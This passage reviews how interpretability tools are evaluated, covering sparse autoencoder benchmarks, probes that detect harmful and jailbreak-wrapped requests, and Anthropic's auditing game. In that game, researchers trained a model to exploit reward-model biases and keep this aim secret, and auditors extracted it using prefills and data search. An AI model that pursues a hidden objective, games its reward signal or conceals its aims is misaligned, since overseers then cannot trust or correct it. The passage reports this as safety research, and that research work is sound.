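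They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs and found that the SAEs with the best reconstruction were often not the best by other measures. "Matryoshka" SAEs, which learn broad and specific concepts at the same time, reconstructed activations slightly worse than several rivals but did best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and made latents easier to describe, but in most designs they made it harder to isolate a concept in a few latents, perhaps because broad concepts had split into many narrow ones.

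Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) cover a wider range of methods in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They concede that researchers often compare new methods with old ones through ad hoc evaluations that may not generalise. Two of their four tasks, arithmetic and the sentences about Mary and John, were already widely studied. They chose the other two, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects and school science questions, because hardly anyone had studied them. GPT-2 small, the model examined in many circuit papers, gets 92% of the Mary and John sentences right but less than 10% on every other task.

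One part of the benchmark scores methods for finding circuits. Mueller and colleagues keep the connections that a method selects, replace everything else with activations from an altered prompt, and measure how much higher the model scores the original prompt's answer than the altered prompt's. Suppose this difference is 5 in the full model, 1 when they replace everything, and 4 with only the circuit intact. The circuit's faithfulness is (4 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 0.75. They repeat this at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, so that a method can't score well just because it was tested at a convenient size.

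They then compute two scores from the resulting curve. The first is the area under the curve, which is large when a method finds components that help with the task. But a circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out components that hurt the model's performance, and such a circuit doesn't describe what the model does. The second score is therefore the area between the curve and a constant 1, and lower is better. Earlier papers had often searched for circuits with one of these two aims in mind and graded them by the other.

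The other part tests whether a method can find a specific variable. In 12 + 9 = 21, for example, the model may represent somewhere that it has to carry a one. A researcher who thinks she has found the place can replace its value with the value from 12 + 5, where nothing carries. The model should now answer 11. If it gives any other answer, she has found the wrong place or only part of the right one.

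Methods that estimate each component's influence, or that learn which components to switch off, did best at finding circuits. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the kind of automatic search for directions that Makelov and colleagues had criticised, did best at finding variables. SAE latents did no better than ordinary neurons. This is a bad result for SAEs, but the comparison favours DAS because it learns from labelled examples and optimises the same sort of intervention that the benchmark scores. Atticus Geiger helped develop DAS before he helped design the benchmark. A private test set protects against memorised answers, but it does not correct for the similarity between what DAS optimises and what the benchmark scores.

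Outsiders can at least submit better methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how workshop organisers turned the benchmark into a community-wide comparison of methods, which is close to what the 2022 survey had asked for.

### Random baselines

A benchmark is of little use if a bad tool can do well on it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested this on artificial data. They generated 3,200 random directions in a space of only 100 dimensions to serve as the true features, and formed each activation by adding about 20 of them together. They then trained four types of SAE with exactly 3,200 latents and the right sparsity, information that researchers don't have for a real model.

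In one version, some features were much more common than others, as seems to be true in real networks. All four types explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active latents for each input, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%. Another type, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200 features.

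The SAEs that did badly had learned mainly the most common features, which explains how they could reconstruct much of the data while finding few of the features. Under the probabilities used in the paper, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature occurrences in the data. Missing the rarer features might not bother a developer, but the features that safety researchers most want to find in a chat model, such as those for deception or for help with weapons, are presumably among them.

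Korznikov and colleagues made the unrealistic assumption that features occur independently, though they argue that a realistic test would only be harder. TopK's near-perfect score shows that an SAE can do the simpler task, so the other designs' low scores are evidence against those designs and the reconstruction measure, not against SAEs in general.

There are no true features to count in real models, so the researchers compared trained SAEs with SAEs whose training was restricted. An SAE's encoder decides which latents fire, and its decoder contains the directions the latents stand for. In one baseline, the researchers froze the decoder at random directions. In another, they froze the encoder in the same way. In a third, "soft-frozen" baseline, the decoder could learn, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, where 1 means that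 two directions are the same.

The baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on the editing test with Paris and Japan. If an SAE with random parts does about as well as a fully trained one, a high score is no evidence that the trained one has learned the model's features.

These near-ties depend heavily on the soft-frozen version, though, whose latents can still learn quite a lot. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, the activations of the main model they used, Gemma-2-2B, contain 2,304 numbers, and two random directions in that space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The strictly frozen versions did clearly worse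 at reconstruction (0.58 and 0.60, against 0.85) and at editing (roughly 0.6, against a little over 0.7).

The criticism of sparse probing still holds despite this objection. At one level of sparsity, an SAE with a random decoder scored 0.70, the same as a fully trained one. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by luck, and the same selection problem arises with neurons. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs.

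David Chanin, who helped build SAEBench, reached a similar conclusion about some of its measures. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) recommends that nobody use spurious correlation removal or targeted probe perturbation. When he deleted 500 latents at a time, SAEs scored worse on both measures the longer he trained them. He also built a perfect SAE from the true features of an artificial dataset, and it scored below 11 of 35 ordinary SAEs on spurious correlation removal at the standard setting. Both measures had contributed to the good results of Matryoshka SAEs, so the lead of these SAEs is less certain than it seemed, although they also did well on sparse probing, absorption and RAVEL.

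Most of the other measures were too noisy for the comparisons developers make between similar SAEs. Chanin trained four similar variants of one SAE design, three times each, and only seven of 34 scores could reliably distinguish the variants. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. Reconstruction was the most precise measure available, which may help explain why the field competed on it for so long even though nobody knew how much it mattered.

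### Readable latents and useful ones

A well-labeled latent is more useful to an engineer if turning it up also changes the model's output. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether more interpretable SAEs are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, scored their interpretability with SAEBench, and measured steering with AxBench, which uses a language model to grade the steered replies. Each reply gets three grades from 0 to 2, for how well it includes the intended concept, follows the user's instruction and reads as fluent text. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a 0 on any of them gives 0 overall.

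Wang and colleagues compared every pair of SAEs and found a rank correlation of about 0.30 between interpretability and steering performance. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE in a pair also steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among SAEs with about 50 active latents per token. It weakened as that number rose and may have turned negative at around 500, although that estimate is too uncertain to rely on.

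The researchers then measured how much turning up each latent changed the model's confidence about the next word, and steered with the latents that changed it most instead of choosing them at random. Steering scores were about 50% higher than with the best existing selection method, but they no longer correlated with interpretability.

Automated interpretability and steering scores can differ because the first measures whether someone can predict which texts activate a latent, while the second depends on what the latent does to the output. A latent can be easy to recognise but have little effect. In Casper's terms, success at one kind of prediction doesn't guarantee control. Noise in either score would also weaken the correlation, and Chanin's results suggest there is a lot of noise. Developers who want better steering should still measure steering directly.

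### Whether a leaderboard can rank understanding

Some researchers take these failures as evidence that the comparison with ImageNet was a mistake. In most of machine learning, researchers can use a public score to reject bad ideas quickly, so they can be careless about method and still make progress. Interpretability has no score that establishes whether researchers understand a network's internals, so if they are just as careless, they will fool themselves. The standard example is a study in which researchers applied the methods of neuroscience to an old microprocessor, which engineers fully understand, and got plausible accounts that missed how it processes information.

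The example also supports the other side, because the known answer exposed the failure. Most of these sceptics would agree, and would welcome tests on networks whose workings are known. They would accept the result as one piece of evidence for or against a particular claim, but they don't want researchers to spend their time raising a score. They say that before publishing, a researcher should ask how she might be wrong and design an experiment that would reveal it.

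Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic object for a different reason. They think a field that is still working out its goals needs room to explore, and that fixed metrics would define too early what counts as a result. Potts has some sympathy with this but thinks the absence of benchmarks favours well-known groups, because Anthropic's ideas get attention anyway, while an unknown group with an odd idea may need a good score to get a hearing. He and his colleagues built AxBench in a few months with very little money, so he doesn't see why a field can't explore freely and also keep some common tests. I think he is right about inexpensive tests, though they can still measure the wrong thing.

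The more common worry is that a measure will stop tracking what it was meant to measure once people optimise for it, as happened with reconstruction. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge the risk when they call a benchmark "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field". Private test sets and unfamiliar tasks stop people from tuning a method to known questions, but they don't help if the questions are the wrong ones. Karvonen and colleagues chose not to combine their eight measures into a single score because any weighting would be arbitrary and hide the trade-offs.

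The two camps are closer on what makes a measure good. Chanin wants scores that rise as an SAE trains, barely change across repeated tests, and match the ground truth where it is known. Korznikov and colleagues would take a new SAE more seriously if it beat their frozen versions by a wide margin. These requirements concern the quality of the measure, so a sceptic about leaderboards could accept all of them.

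Casper and Google DeepMind ask for more than Chanin and Korznikov, whose criteria an SAE could meet completely and still lose to a linear probe at recognising harmful requests. Casper wants benchmarks, open to other methods, in which a tool has to predict, control or replace part of a realistic network, such as one with planted trojans. In his follow-up contest, people could use any method, "mechanistic interpretability or not", to find four secret trojans in an image classifier. DeepMind would accept a measure only if success on it would change the team's mind about a goal that matters, and reconstruction error did not meet that condition.

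## Weak baselines: sparse autoencoders against linear probes

Researchers testing a new tool have to choose the baseline as carefully as the task, because a weak baseline makes the tool look better than it is. This happened more than once with sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

Research on image networks gave the field an early warning. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how much generated images help people predict what a network will do. They used the method and the type of network from *Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine images that strongly excited one channel and nine that had the opposite effect, then chose which of two new photographs would also excite the channel.

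Participants were right 82% of the time when guided by generated images and 92% of the time when guided by ordinary photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster and felt more confident with the photographs. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a baseline and did not expect them to work better.

One could object that the photographs had an advantage because the test used photographs too. Borowski and colleagues replied that people mainly want to know how networks treat natural images. That seems fair for most engineering purposes, but less so for finding strange inputs that might break the network.

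Another of their results weakens Casper's charge of cherry-picking. Participants did about as well with randomly chosen channels as with channels picked for being easy to interpret. Casper was right that typical generated images look murkier than the published ones, but the typical ones may be nearly as informative. Only ten people took part in this experiment, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

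Defenders of generated images say that they complement photographs. If every photograph that excites a neuron shows a dog on grass, you can't tell from the photographs whether the neuron responds to the dog or the grass, but an image generated to excite it might contain only fur. *Feature Visualization* made this general argument in 2017, while granting that photographs show more variety and include inputs that excite a neuron only weakly. When Casper asked why one shouldn't just use the photographs, a reader of his post pointed to this argument. Someone in the thread accepted it and had never heard anyone claim that generated images are simply better, but still thought that rigorous tests on tasks would have made a stronger case. One such test would be whether people predict a neuron's responses better with both kinds of image than with photographs alone. Borowski and colleagues left that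 experiment to future work.

### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, published an experiment that helped change the team's mind about SAEs. They reasoned that SAEs should already make something new possible if they were ever going to help with ambitious goals, such as finding out whether a model is faking good behaviour. They chose to test SAEs on detecting harmful requests, the task from the chat-model example, because it has an objective score, other people care about it, and the team thought SAEs might have an advantage.

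The harmful training requests came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, both public collections. To make the task harder, the researchers wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules, such as by having it play a character. They also put some harmful-looking texts inside harmless requests. "How many words are in the following text: How do I build a bomb?" contains a dangerous question but requires only a word count, so a detector can't just flag the word "bomb".

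This gave them 4,046 training examples. They built the out-of-distribution (OOD) test from 3,850 examples in other collections, with jailbreaks and harmless disguises that had not appeared in training. One of the new disguises asked the model for synonyms of the key words in a harmful request.

They scored each detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector gives a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If a detector scores two harmful requests at 2 and 0.5, and two harmless ones at 1 and −1.5, the harmful request scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

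The team trained its detectors on activations from Gemma 2 9B, a chat model from Google. One kind of detector used a single SAE latent. Another, called a *k*-sparse probe, used the *k* most relevant latents, where *k* is small. As a further check, the team trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations.

| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | AUROC of 1.0 on training data and about 0.999 OOD |
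| Best single latent | Worse than the linear probe, though close in some cases |
| 2 to 50 latents | Nearly perfect on familiar data, worse OOD |
| Linear probe on the reconstruction | About 0.002 lower than on the activations for familiar data, 0.048 lower OOD |

The linear probe ranked only about one pair in a thousand incorrectly on jailbreaks it had not been trained on. AUROC measures only the ranking, so an engineer would still have to choose a threshold for the alarm, and one that worked on the training data might not work on a new kind of request.

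Smith and colleagues give two slightly different accounts of how SAE probes using several latents compare with the linear probe. In their summary, they call OOD performance "distinctly worse" and say that it took about 20 latents to fit the training data. In their detailed results, they say that five or more latents largely close the gap, though a small one usually remains. The SAE probes don't beat the linear probe in either account. They also worried that their SAEs had seen too little conversation, so they trained them further on chat data, which closed about half the gap.

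The team had expected the opposite result on the OOD examples. A classifier can learn real signs of harm, or it can learn coincidences that hold only in its training data. If the harmful training requests often involved role-play, for example, a classifier might learn to detect role-play and then miss other jailbreaks. An ordinary probe has thousands of weights that can fit such coincidences, while a probe limited to a few latents for danger or violence is much less able to fit them. The argument depended on harmful intent being a fairly simple combination of such concepts and on the SAE having found them.

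Either assumption could be wrong. If harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few concepts, even a perfect SAE would not help. The SAE may also have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them. Or it may have represented the coincidences just as well as the real signs, in which case training a probe on its latents would not favor the real signs. The team guessed that several of these explanations were true, and said it was now confused about whether even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe here.

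The probe on the reconstruction helps separate these explanations. It can use everything the SAE preserves, so its score doesn't depend on whether harmful intent is simple. Its OOD score was still 0.048 lower, meaning it got about one pair in twenty wrong instead of one in a thousand. The SAE had therefore discarded information that the detector needed.

SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. While preparing it, they looked at the latents that best separated harmful from harmless examples, and one seemed to respond to question marks. They then found that some harmless examples were questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions. A probe could have scored well just by detecting question marks, and the team was not sure it would have noticed this with linear probes alone. Fixing such flaws made the final comparison slightly unfair to SAEs, because the researchers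 then trained the linear probe on data that an SAE had helped them clean.

The team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority, and speculated that the whole field had put too much effort into it. It still wanted to use SAEs to explore mysterious failures in models, and it wanted other researchers to work on the known defects of SAEs instead of the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. The linear probe's success had surprised the team almost as much as the SAEs' failure, and the team expected that companies could use such probes to monitor their models cheaply.

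### Early gains against stronger baselines

A few months earlier, Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage for SAEs. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, October 2024) presented preliminary results on detecting attempts to misuse biology. Evidence of misuse can appear anywhere in a prompt, so the researchers took each latent's highest value across all tokens (max-pooling) and trained a classifier on those values. They trained the baseline classifier on the model's raw activations, max-pooled in the same way.

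Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, thought this baseline was too weak. A latent is supposed to stand for something, so its highest value shows whether that thing appeared anywhere in the prompt. A single number in the raw activations usually stands for nothing in particular, so its highest value is much less informative. They replaced the baseline with a probe that learns which tokens to look at:

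$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

Here *x*<sub>t</sub> contains the activations for token *t*. The probe learns *q*, which determines each token's weight *a*<sub>t</sub>, and *v*, which measures how strongly each token indicates the property. If three tokens get weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and their measurements from *v* are −1, 0 and 4, the score is 3.1.

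When every method used only the last token of the prompt, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Max-pooled SAE probes, which use every token, beat those last-token baselines on 19.6%, but only on 8.7% when the baselines could also use every token. Kantamneni and colleagues add that Anthropic's dataset may have been one of the few on which SAEs win, but they could not check because they had no access to it.

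This was a small part of a much larger comparison covering 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one statement follows from another. For each task, the researchers trained five kinds of ordinary classifier, picked the one that did best on validation data, and measured its AUROC on separate test data. They then repeated the procedure with SAE probes among the options. An engineer who can use whatever works best faces much the same choice when deciding whether SAEs are worth adding.

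With plenty of training data, an SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly, which can happen because a method sometimes does best on validation data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues had not expected SAEs to help under these easy conditions. They hoped SAEs would help where ordinary probes struggle, so they tried as few as two training examples, very unequal numbers of yes and no answers, and data with up to half the labels wrong. SAEs did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions.

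They also tested eight datasets on which the test examples differed in kind from the training data, and SAE probes often did worse than an ordinary linear probe. In one, the task was to recognise the phrase "living room". A single latent did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French. Someone who had read only the English examples would have thought "living room" was a good label for the latent.

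SAEs helped researchers find flaws in datasets, but ordinary probes could do some of this too. In a dataset of human and AI-generated text, one SAE latent distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation. The AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space. The researchers later found the same flaw without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at what activated it most. Smith and colleagues accept that, given more time, they could plausibly have found the flaws in their own datasets in a similar way.

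SAEs still have some advantages for this purpose. An ordinary probe gives only one direction, so it tends to reveal only the most important pattern, while SAE latents can reveal several separately. Public tools also exist for browsing latents. In a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent did considerably better than the ordinary probe on sentences with wrong labels, presumably because the SAE had never trained on those labels. An engineer with little time might also reasonably prefer an SAE that someone else has already trained.

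Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both studies, so the two are not independent. But both had helped develop SAEs, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

DeepMind's decision also rested on results outside probing. Smith and colleagues cited work in which SAEs failed to beat other methods at making a model forget dangerous knowledge, and AxBench, the steering benchmark, on which SAEs lost to simpler methods. They thought the few successes against proper baselines mostly came from narrow settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (compact patterns for searching text). They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which SAEs win.

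The steering result may partly reflect a poor choice of latents, since Wang, Hu and colleagues later got better scores by choosing them differently. But they measured this gain against other ways of choosing latents, so it doesn't show that SAEs now steer as well as simpler methods.

### What a lost comparison counts against

Sam Marks of Anthropic disagreed with the DeepMind researchers about what their experiment showed. He did not think that a probe on a few latents tests whether an SAE represents concepts cleanly or breaks activations down completely. Even if an SAE did both perfectly, he argued, such a probe might generalise no better than an ordinary one. He thought the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, and he had already found the case for that somewhat weak. He was glad that researchers were working on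 applications, but thought they often picked ones where interpretability had no realistic chance of an advantage.

He is probably right about the probes on a few latents. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise concede that even a model's true features might help only a little. The test has since lost more credibility, because Korznikov and colleagues found in 2026 that SAEs with partly random components score almost as well on it as fully trained ones. An SAE's score on this test may therefore be a poor guide to its quality, whether the score is high or low.

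But this argument doesn't apply to the probe on the reconstruction. If an SAE broke activations down completely, its reconstruction would match the originals, and a linear probe would do equally well on either. DeepMind's probe did noticeably worse on the reconstruction, so the team did have evidence that the breakdown was incomplete.

A DeepMind author replied that the probing experiment was only one reason for the team's change of mind, and that team members disagreed about how much weight it deserved. The other reasons were failures on further tasks, the growing list of known defects in SAEs, and the shortage of convincing successes. The author also defended the task, arguing that if the justification for SAEs is practical, they should help with things people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. The author would have accepted SAEs performing slightly worse than the linear probe,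 but took a large gap to mean that they had failed to find the right concepts.

Marks also thought that many of these results should lower people's opinion of interpretability in general, rather than of SAEs in particular. He considered poor reconstruction a defect of SAEs. But if a method that doesn't use the model's internals does as well as an SAE, he argued, the task didn't require them, and researchers should expect fewer tasks to require them. Marks had revised his own view this way when semantic search, which finds text by its meaning, proved a good baseline in his team's auditing game. When an ordinary probe finds a flaw in a dataset, however, he thought most of the credit moves from SAEs to probes, which are arguably an interpretability method too.

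This is an odd defense of SAEs, because it spreads the blame over the whole field. The two conclusions are also compatible. Another participant, who had worked on related experiments, had become less hopeful about interpretability in general and also thought SAEs had achieved too little for the effort put into them.

How far the comparison counts against interpretability depends partly on whether a linear probe is itself an interpretability method. Marks says it is not if the researcher uses it only as a classifier and makes no use of the direction it finds. By that rule, a harmfulness probe that an engineer uses only to set off an alarm is a rival to interpretability. She is doing interpretability if she steers the model with the probe's direction, or reads the texts that activate it to learn what it stands for.

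This seems a sensible rule for judging the field's record. A probe that triggers an alarm doesn't explain how the model works, and researchers were already training probes in 2016. So although engineers have no reason to care which field gets credit for probes, the success of probes does little to answer Casper's charge that circuit research had produced no competitive tools.

Both sides made concessions. Marks accepted that SAEs had disappointed people who hoped to list everything in a model exhaustively and accurately, a plan known as enumerative safety. He had never relied on that plan. He thought that if interpretability would ever be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already, which is close to the premise of DeepMind's experiment. He also agreed with a second respondent, whose views he grouped with Nanda's, that SAEs are best understood as a way of clustering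 activations and are unlikely to discover a model's "true" directions.

The DeepMind author agreed that the choice of tasks could be much better and asked Marks for suggestions. The second respondent largely accepted that good baselines should lower one's opinion of the whole field, and admitted that methods that don't look inside a model often suffice today. The respondent still considered interpretability worthwhile because those methods might not suffice for future models.

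### Removing gender from a classifier

Marks's example of a suitable task came from a 2024 study that he and his colleagues had written and Casper had praised. They trained a linear probe to tell nurses from professors using Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. In their training data, every nurse was a woman and every professor was a man. A probe can do well on such data by detecting gender alone, but it will then misclassify male nurses.

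Their method, called SHIFT, begins by finding the SAE latents that the classifier relies on. A person inspects each latent and judges whether it is relevant to predicting profession. The researchers then delete the irrelevant latents, in this case those for gender, and can train the classifier a little more on the same data. The corrected classifier depended much less on gender when they tested it on biographies in which gender no longer predicted profession.

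The post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that this task is too easy to show that SAEs are useful. Biographies reveal gender largely through particular words, such as "she" and "his", so a researcher can delete those words and train an ordinary probe on what remains. In one run, a probe trained this way on the biased data classified 92.7% of the unbiased biographies correctly. A probe trained on unbiased data, which ought to be close to the best possible, scored 89%. Deleting words clearly works, though the small lead probably means little because it comes from a single run.

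Marks conceded that the task was easier than he had thought and that he was now less confident SHIFT would work on harder ones. He maintained that SHIFT is one of very few techniques that can remove a known but unwanted signal without any labelled examples in which that signal and the intended one differ. Deleting words can also do this, but only if the signal is confined to particular words.

He worries about a model trained by rewarding answers that people believe to be correct. The model could learn to report either what it thinks is true or what it thinks those people believe, and the two answers are the same whenever the people are right. No list of words distinguishes the two, and the people can't easily collect examples in which they themselves are wrong. If a researcher could identify the latents for what other people believe, she might delete those latents.

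One commenter doubted that this problem would arise in practice, because a team willing to put so much effort into interpretability could put the same effort into creating the missing data. Another suspected that SHIFT already uses such data, because researchers label a latent by reading general text that activates it, and general text mentions male nurses. One of the researchers behind SHIFT strongly expected the labels to be about as good if they were based on the biased biographies alone, but had no result to confirm this.

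Defenders of SHIFT also disagree about why it is valuable. One commenter liked that it can expose a false cue that nobody has noticed, whereas a researcher who deletes words has to know about the cue beforehand. Marks was not sure that interpretability is useful for discovering such cues. He attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding unanticipated problems, and most of the rest to cases where the data can't separate a good mechanism from a bad one. He thought Nanda and the second respondent saw nearly all the value in discovery. If so, the two sides would want to test SAEs on different tasks, and neither would be much troubled by a failure on the other's tasks.

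Marks did describe one kind of probing experiment he would accept as fair, in which a person uses her understanding of the latents to choose which ones a probe may use, and researchers then test the probe OOD. Kantamneni and colleagues had run a similar experiment with a language model in place of the person. For three tasks on which SAE probes had generalised badly, they took the eight most relevant latents, had OpenAI's o1 rank them by their written descriptions, and dropped the lowest-ranked ones. On two of the tasks, keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the OOD AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052. On the third, the probe seemed to need all eight.

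These gains were much smaller than what the probes had lost on the new data. A person might choose latents better than o1 did, but that would not have helped much with "living room". The latent that o1 ranked first had the right description but did not respond to the French phrase at all.

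## Auditing games as a blind test of usefulness

Sam Marks thought researchers were testing interpretability on the wrong tasks, and he had helped design one he considered better, an auditing game. In such a game, one team trains a hidden property into a model, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic described their game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), and most later work on auditing games builds on it.

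Suppose one team trains the chat model from the earlier examples to explain bombs to anyone who claims to teach chemistry. An auditor could ask about bombs repeatedly and get only refusals. She can use any method that works, and might find the flaw by posing as many kinds of user, by searching the training data, or by noticing that a latent for teachers is unusually active on harmful requests.

This design addresses several criticisms at once. The auditors can't pick an example that suits their method, because another team chose the target. They can't settle for a plausible explanation, because that team knows the right answer. The target can be a commercial model instead of a toy model. A team that only talks to the model competes with one that studies its activations, so the experiment includes a baseline. In 2022, Räuker and colleagues had proposed tests with planted flaws.

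Auditing games still allow one kind of selection, because the team that trains the model decides what to hide. Researchers who build interpretability tools might unintentionally hide something their tools are good at finding. A game between human teams also doesn't answer the charge that interpretability takes too much labour.

### How four teams searched for a hidden objective

Companies often train a chat model using a reward model, a second model that scores replies in place of a human judge. Marks and colleagues wanted their version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly, even when it knew users would dislike the result.

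According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly digest of research papers, the researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes and for a particular way of writing variable names in Python. Then they fine-tuned it on conversations in which an assistant exploited 47 of these biases. The model also exploited the other five, which the conversations had not demonstrated, so it had apparently learned the general aim of pleasing reward models rather than just 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it to keep this aim secret.

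Four teams then investigated the model, and three of them found the objective. Two of the three could use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and they quickly found latents related to reward model biases. The third had no SAE but could search the training data and sample from the model without restrictions. It used a prefill, writing the opening of the model's reply and letting the model continue. The opening imitated the model's private notes to itself about what not to mention. The losing team could only chat with the model, as an ordinary customer would.

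The result is good evidence that SAEs can help people find something they were not told to look for. A label on a latent led two teams to the right answer when they could easily have been wrong. The result is weak evidence that SAEs are necessary, since one team won without them. The losing team lacked the training data and unrestricted sampling as well as the SAE, so its failure doesn't show which of these mattered. Each team also played only once, and if one of four equally good teams was bound to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the restricted team.

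Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues later traced circuits in the same model. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, they found that features related to the biases were active whenever the model spoke as the assistant, regardless of topic. If hidden aims generally work like this, an auditor would not need to guess which topic triggers them. This was not a blind test, however, because everyone already knew the model's hidden aim by then.

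### Searching the training data instead

After the game, the researchers compared eight auditing techniques, now knowing the model's objective. Analysing the training data and reading SAE latents worked best. They also got promising results by having the model play a character other than the assistant, because that character shares the assistant's knowledge but not its training not to reveal the objective.

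An auditor can search training data by keyword only if she already knows which words to look for. Semantic search mostly avoids this problem. A model turns each document into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. It does the same for the auditor's question, and the search returns the documents whose lists are closest to the question's. If she asks about assistants that try to impress their graders, she may find a document about reward models that uses none of her words.

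Semantic search did well enough in this game to lower Marks's opinion of interpretability as a whole, though it hardly changed his opinion of SAEs in particular. This is a significant concession, because Marks was the lead researcher on the game and it had been one of the best advertisements for SAEs.

But he conceded only part of the case. Semantic search needs access to the training data, which outside auditors usually don't have. It also needs the data to describe the problem, as thousands of words did explicitly in this game. When a model picks up a bad goal by accident, nobody has written documents explaining it. An SAE trained on the finished model doesn't depend on such documents in the same way, although they probably made the relevant latents easier to recognise in this game.

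### The game on Casper's scale

Casper had begun to soften his view before the game took place. Later in 2024 he sorted safety-oriented interpretability research into five levels of rigour. At the lowest level, researchers assert an interpretation. At the second, they test a simple prediction from it. At the third, they do a useful task, but only in a toy setting, on hand-picked examples or "under a streetlight", meaning where it is easy to look. At the fourth, their tool does something useful that other methods do less well or can't do at all. Work at the fifth level would also have to reduce risk more than it speeds up AI capabilities, and he thought no work had done so.

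Casper now believed that one study had just reached the fourth level. In 2023 Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to expert players, who found them useful. Casper put Marks's earlier work on removing gender from a classifier at the third level. Neel Nanda asked forecasters whether SAEs or similar methods would beat baselines on a downstream task within a year. They gave this a 63% chance, which Casper thought was too low.

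He wrote in that post that mechanistic interpretability might be on the verge of being useful, though he did not withdraw any of his charges. He wondered whether he had spent too much time on its failures and not enough on what would happen if it succeeded. He feared that companies would use successful tools to make their systems more capable.

By this scale, the game clearly improves on the work that Casper criticised in May 2024. The auditors worked blind on a commercial model, so the charges of relying on toy models and hand-picked demonstrations have little force against it. Whether it reaches the fourth level depends on how strictly one reads his requirement that interpretability do better than other techniques. SAEs did better than chatting with the model, but not clearly better than a good search of the training data or a well-chosen prefill.

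### Agents in place of human auditors

People can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced human players with AI agents, which can restart from the same state as often as necessary. Researchers can then test whether a tool helps by giving it to only some of the agents and comparing how often each group succeeds.

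An agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved Marks's game 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on early ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings with another process, the success rate rose to 42%. If attempts were independent, four would include at least one success about 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 0.43), so the combined system still discarded a lot of good work. The agents had to generate the right hypothesis, and the system then had to distinguish it from the wrong ones.

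Anthropic reported that both interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning. In one example, an agent used interpretability tools to examine the activations of the model it was auditing, and formed the odd hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often. When the agent asked for advice about a trip to Switzerland, the model suggested packing bottled water, which confirmed the hypothesis.

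The researchers developed and tested the agent on the same game, so the success rates may be too high. They also warned that their agents sometimes failed in ways people wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation. A tool that helps an agent may therefore not help a person, and vice versa.

Two more agents in the project had tasks other than finding a single secret. One wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher specified, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other held hundreds of conversations at once and exposed seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

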